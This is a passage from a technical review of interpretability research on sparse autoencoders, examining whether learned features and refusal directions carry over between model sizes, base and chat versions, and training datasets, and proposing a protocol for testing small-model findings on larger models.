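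For each SAE, the researcher can count how many latents must be ablated on held-out prompts to remove half of the model's preference for the right answer, and measure how much this changes unrelated outputs. The researcher should also report how much of the effect comes from the reconstruction error, because a frozen decoder leaves more of the activation unexplained. If this takes 20 latents in the trained SAE and 200 in the frozen one, the trained directions describe the behaviour much more compactly. If it takes about 20 in both and unrelated outputs change by similar amounts, the top latents may be no more than a convenient set of directions for the edit, even if their labels are easy to read.

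## Carrying features over to other models and other texts

Random controls can show that a latent matters in the model that supplied the activations, on the text the researcher tried. Claims about deployed models usually also assume that a larger model has the same feature and uses it in the same way when people talk to it. Changing the model or the text can make such a claim false, and in experiments that test the two changes separately, changing the text is often the bigger problem.

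### Similar spaces in different models

Cosine similarity doesn't work for latents from different models, because their directions lie in different spaces. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, get around this in two steps. They first run both models on the same text and pair each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activations correlate with it most strongly. This requires the models to split text into the same tokens. They then check whether the decoder directions of the paired latents are arranged similarly, using two measures:

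- **SVCCA** (singular value canonical correlation analysis) reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions, then finds the linear combinations of those dimensions that correlate best across the two sets. A score near 1 means that a linear map could carry one arrangement almost exactly onto the other.
- **RSA** (representational similarity analysis) computes the distance between every two directions in each set and correlates the two lists of distances. It tests whether latents that are close together in one model are also close together in the other.

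For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70 and the RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.009 and 0.0004 for random pairings. The two models therefore arrange some of their latents alike, but an RSA of 0.195 is a weak correlation, so distances between latents in one model poorly predict those in the other. Middle layers were generally the most similar, and the first layer scored no better than chance.

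These scores describe a selected minority of latents. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs in which a latent fired most strongly on punctuation, spaces or special tokens, pairs with no top token in common, and pairs in which several latents shared a partner. Only about 10% to 30% of the pairs remained. The filters can also change the scores a lot. For one pair of Pythia layers, removing the pairs with shared partners raised the SVCCA score from 0.03 to 0.35.

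As a control, Lan and colleagues compared SAEs trained on Pythia-70M with SAEs trained on a version of it with random weights. The similarity scores were very low, which suggests that the similarity between models comes from what they learned and not just from the text. But the SAEs for this control were trained on only 100 million tokens. Two such SAEs for the same trained model, with different seeds, had an average similarity of 0.376 at matching layers. SAEs this unreliable could miss a real similarity, which weakens the control.

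### Why similar spaces don't give matching latents

SVCCA compares two sets of directions as wholes, so two SAEs with a high score may still divide their spaces differently. Lan and colleagues don't claim that latents correspond one to one.

Suppose a small model's SAE has one latent for the names of months. The larger model's SAE has two, one for months in full dates and one for months elsewhere, and each fires on half of the mentions. If all three latents fire with the same strength, the small model's latent has a correlation of about 0.71 with each of the other two. The procedure would pair it with one of them, and the pair would pass every filter because both latents fire on month names. But ablating the larger model's latent in that pair would leave the other half of the mentions unchanged.

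Agreement between individual pairs doesn't guarantee a similar arrangement either. Lan and colleagues mention a set of pairs whose activations had an average correlation of about 0.6 but whose SVCCA score was only about 0.03.

### From a base model to its chat version

The comparison is easier between a base model and its chat version, because the chat model starts as a copy of the base model. Their activation vectors have the same length, so a researcher can use the base model's SAE on the chat model without changing it. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tried this with Mistral-7B in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), using SAEs with about 131,000 latents.

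| SAE trained on | Used on | Increase in loss | Variance explained | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.12 | 68% | 95 |
| Chat | Base | 0.28 | 53% | 72 |
| Chat | Chat | 0.08 | 69% | 101 |
| Base | Chat | 0.10 | 61% | 126 |

In the chat model, the base SAE preserved predictions almost as well as the chat SAE, though it used more latents and explained less of the variance. The chat SAE transferred noticeably less well to the base model. Kissane and colleagues got similar results with a small Qwen model.

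One of the two exceptions they found was activations with extreme norms, mostly at the start of a text and at line breaks. These made up less than 1% of the total but worsened the results so much that the figures above exclude them. Training the base SAE on another 5 million tokens from the chat model fixed the problem, whereas training a new SAE took 800 million tokens.

The other exception was the first version of Gemma 2B, where transfer failed. Fine-tuning had changed that model's weights by an unusually large amount. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a course project, found the same contrast between fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Mistral-7B.

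Lan and colleagues also compared SAEs for the base and chat versions of this Gemma model, and got an SVCCA score of 0.84, higher than for the two sizes of Gemma 2. The results are compatible, because SVCCA ignores any change that a linear map can undo, while a transferred SAE keeps its original directions. The score also covers only about half of the latent pairs. High similarity between two feature spaces therefore doesn't mean that an SAE will work in both.

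#### The same dictionary, different latents

Even when an SAE transfers well, fine-tuning can change what its latents do. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models and ran the base and chat versions on the same web text. On 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer, the two versions' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. On those tokens, only 10% to 50% of the latents active in either version were active in both.

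Galichin and colleagues then studied refusals in Gemma 2 2B. Arditi and others (2024) had found that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Researchers find this direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 latents that responded most to harmful instructions in each version of the model. Only five were on both lists.

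They combined the latents on each list to approximate the refusal direction, then added the result to the chat model's activations. The chat model refused harmless requests about half the time with its own latents and less than 5% of the time with the base model's. Latents chosen in the base model would therefore have been mostly the wrong ones for the chat model, although the SAE itself transferred. Part of the difference may come from the token positions, since the base activations were taken at a line break and the chat activations at the end of the chat template.

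Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly puts existing features to new uses. They cite similar evidence for reasoning models from Ward and others (2025), who found a direction in a base model that induces backtracking and that reasoning training amplifies. However, an SAE trained only on a base model can't contain a latent for a feature that fine-tuning adds. The 64 chat latents had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the refusal direction, so something new could account for part of the rest. Crosscoders are better suited to this question because they learn one dictionary for both models, in which each latent has a separate direction for each model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studies this method.

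### When the training text leaves a concept out

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), Kissane and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the SAE's training text. They trained two SAEs on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens. One used the Pile, mostly web text, and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots.

The two SAEs differed modestly on the usual measures. On conversations, the chat-trained SAE explained 81% of the variance and increased the loss by 0.39, while the Pile-trained one explained 75% and increased it by 0.50. But it took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to approximate the refusal direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE. That latent fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. Ablating its direction changed the model's refusals more than ablating the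 closest latent in the Pile SAE, which fired on harmful words such as "bomb" and seemed to represent harm in general.

Kissane and colleagues suggest that this is because web text often mentions harmful things but rarely contains harmful requests. Their explanation fits the finding that, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept's frequency largely determined whether it got its own latent. Someone who searched only the Pile SAE might have concluded that the model had no specific feature for refusing.

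The training text mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on conversations recovered the chat model's refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. Galichin and colleagues found something similar for reconstruction. Switching from web text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5% (presumably percentage points), and then switching from the base to the chat model added 2% to 3%. But Qwen2.5 showed little loss at either step, which they attribute to conversations in the base models' training data.

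The refusal study used one small model and trained one SAE per combination of text and model, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the gap. The refusal direction is also an imperfect standard. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds several geometrically different directions for refusal and related behaviour that work about equally well for steering, so an SAE could match one of them poorly and still contain another.

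A latent chosen on one kind of text may also fail on another, even within the same model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested Gemma 2 latents chosen to detect whether a question is answerable, and found that they transferred inconsistently to other datasets.

### A dictionary for medicine

If an SAE's training text matters this much, it makes sense to train a separate SAE for each subject. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) argue that a general SAE uses most of its latents on common patterns, and that a reasonably sized SAE trained on one domain can learn all the features that domain needs. This is probably the best argument for small dictionaries.

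O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 195,000 medical questions with their answers, or roughly 50 million tokens. They compared these with Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google DeepMind had trained on at least 80 times as many tokens. The medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance at every level of sparsity and did less damage to the model's predictions. The medical SAEs had latents for infectious mononucleosis and for the hair cells of the inner ear. The Gemma Scope latents listed for comparison include ones for "often", "get" and the articles "a" and "an".

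This is good evidence that a dictionary trained on relatively few tokens can reconstruct a model's activations on narrow text better than a general one trained on many more. Training on so few tokens also makes proper controls practical. Twenty medical SAEs, enough for several seeds and several frozen decoders, would need about a quarter of the tokens used for one of the narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs.

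The medical SAEs are small only in that their training text is narrow. Most are not small dictionaries, since they range from 16,384 to about a million latents. O'Neill and colleagues describe no held-out test questions, and their interpretability scores come from the training dataset. About 94% of its examples are from a single collection of multiple-choice entrance exams. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning the style of those exams, and the advantage might shrink on doctors' notes or patients' questions.

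Comparing the medical SAE with one trained on 50 million tokens of general text would show how much of the improvement comes from the medical content. Comparing it with a Gemma Scope SAE trained further on a few million medical tokens would show whether a new dictionary is necessary. It may not be, since a similar adjustment was enough to adapt Mistral's base SAE to the chat model.

The claim that a domain SAE can learn every required feature has the least support. O'Neill and colleagues measured how much variance remained unexplained after combining each SAE's reconstruction with the best linear prediction of its error. More remained for the medical SAEs than for Gemma Scope. They take this as a sign that the medical SAEs captured most of the linear structure, but it also means that these SAEs left more unexplained even with a linear correction. An SAE trained on 50 million tokens may also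 not be reproducible, since most latents in one such SAE for Gemma 2 2B had no close match in an SAE trained for longer.

The paper mentions steering experiments in its discussion but reports no results from them, so there is no evidence yet about how the medical latents affect the model's answers. A researcher could reasonably use such an SAE to identify which latents contributed to Gemma's answer to an exam question, as long as ablations on other questions confirmed the attribution. Those results would not justify inferring that a commercial medical assistant has the same latents or uses them to make diagnoses.

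### Moving to a larger model

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested directly how well features carry over to a larger model. They ran two models from the same family on the same text and fitted a linear map, plus a constant, from each model's residual stream to the other's. If $P$ is the matrix that maps the small model's activations to the large one's, a latent's decoder direction $d_i$ becomes

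$$d_i' = P\,d_i$$

The map in the other direction converts the encoder, so the result is a complete SAE for the larger model.

Moving an SAE from Gemma 2 2B to 9B raised the unexplained variance from 0.21 to 0.42. One reason is that the small model's activations have 2,304 dimensions and the large model's have 3,584. Every transferred direction lies in a subspace of at most 2,304 dimensions, so the transferred SAE cannot represent anything in the other 1,280. Transferred SAEs were more useful as starting points for further training. On Pythia, this reached a high level of explained variance with about 30% to 50% less computation than training an SAE from scratch.

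Chen and colleagues moved an SAE from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium and separated latents that respond to the structure of a sentence from those that respond to its meaning. The structural latents mostly transferred fairly well, while the semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly. This inconsistency matters for safety research because features such as deception would be semantic. Steering vectors that make the model reply in another language also worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

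A transferred direction can also take on a new role. One latent in GPT-2 Small reduced the activity of an attention head. Its direction did the same in GPT-2 Medium, but it also increased attention activity there. Finding the old effect in a larger model therefore doesn't rule out others.

### Testing a small-model finding

A finding from a small model is worth testing on a larger one if it has held up on new prompts, with other seeds and in comparison with random directions, and if the SAE was trained on text similar to the text the claim is about. It helps if the finding also appears in a second model of a different size.

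The hypothesis should also be specific enough for an experiment to disprove. "Large models have a refusal feature" is too vague. A testable version is "a latent that fires at the end of harmful requests accounts for at least 30% of the model's preference for refusing on these prompts". A percentage is better than a number of logits because logit scales can differ between models.

The test could go as follows:

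1. Write down the prompts, target, baseline and predicted effect before looking at the larger model's latents.
2. Train at least two SAEs with different seeds on the larger model, using text similar to the prompts. Choose the matching latent in each by when it fires on half of the prompts. If the models use the same tokens, also map the small model's direction across.
3. On the other half of the prompts, ablate the chosen latent and, in a separate run, remove the mapped direction.
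4. Repeat this with matched random latents. For the mapped direction, use random latents from the small model and map them in the same way.

If the latent fires as expected but ablating it has no more effect than ablating random latents, the larger model probably represents the feature without relying on it for these prompts. If the mapped direction has the predicted effect but no single latent does, the new SAE may have missed the feature or split it across several latents. If neither the direction nor any single latent has the effect, the prediction has failed for this model and these prompts, although the model may represent the feature in another form.

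Outside researchers can do only the first step on a closed model. If they publish their predictions before the developer runs the rest, nobody can change the hypothesis to fit whichever latent the developer finds.
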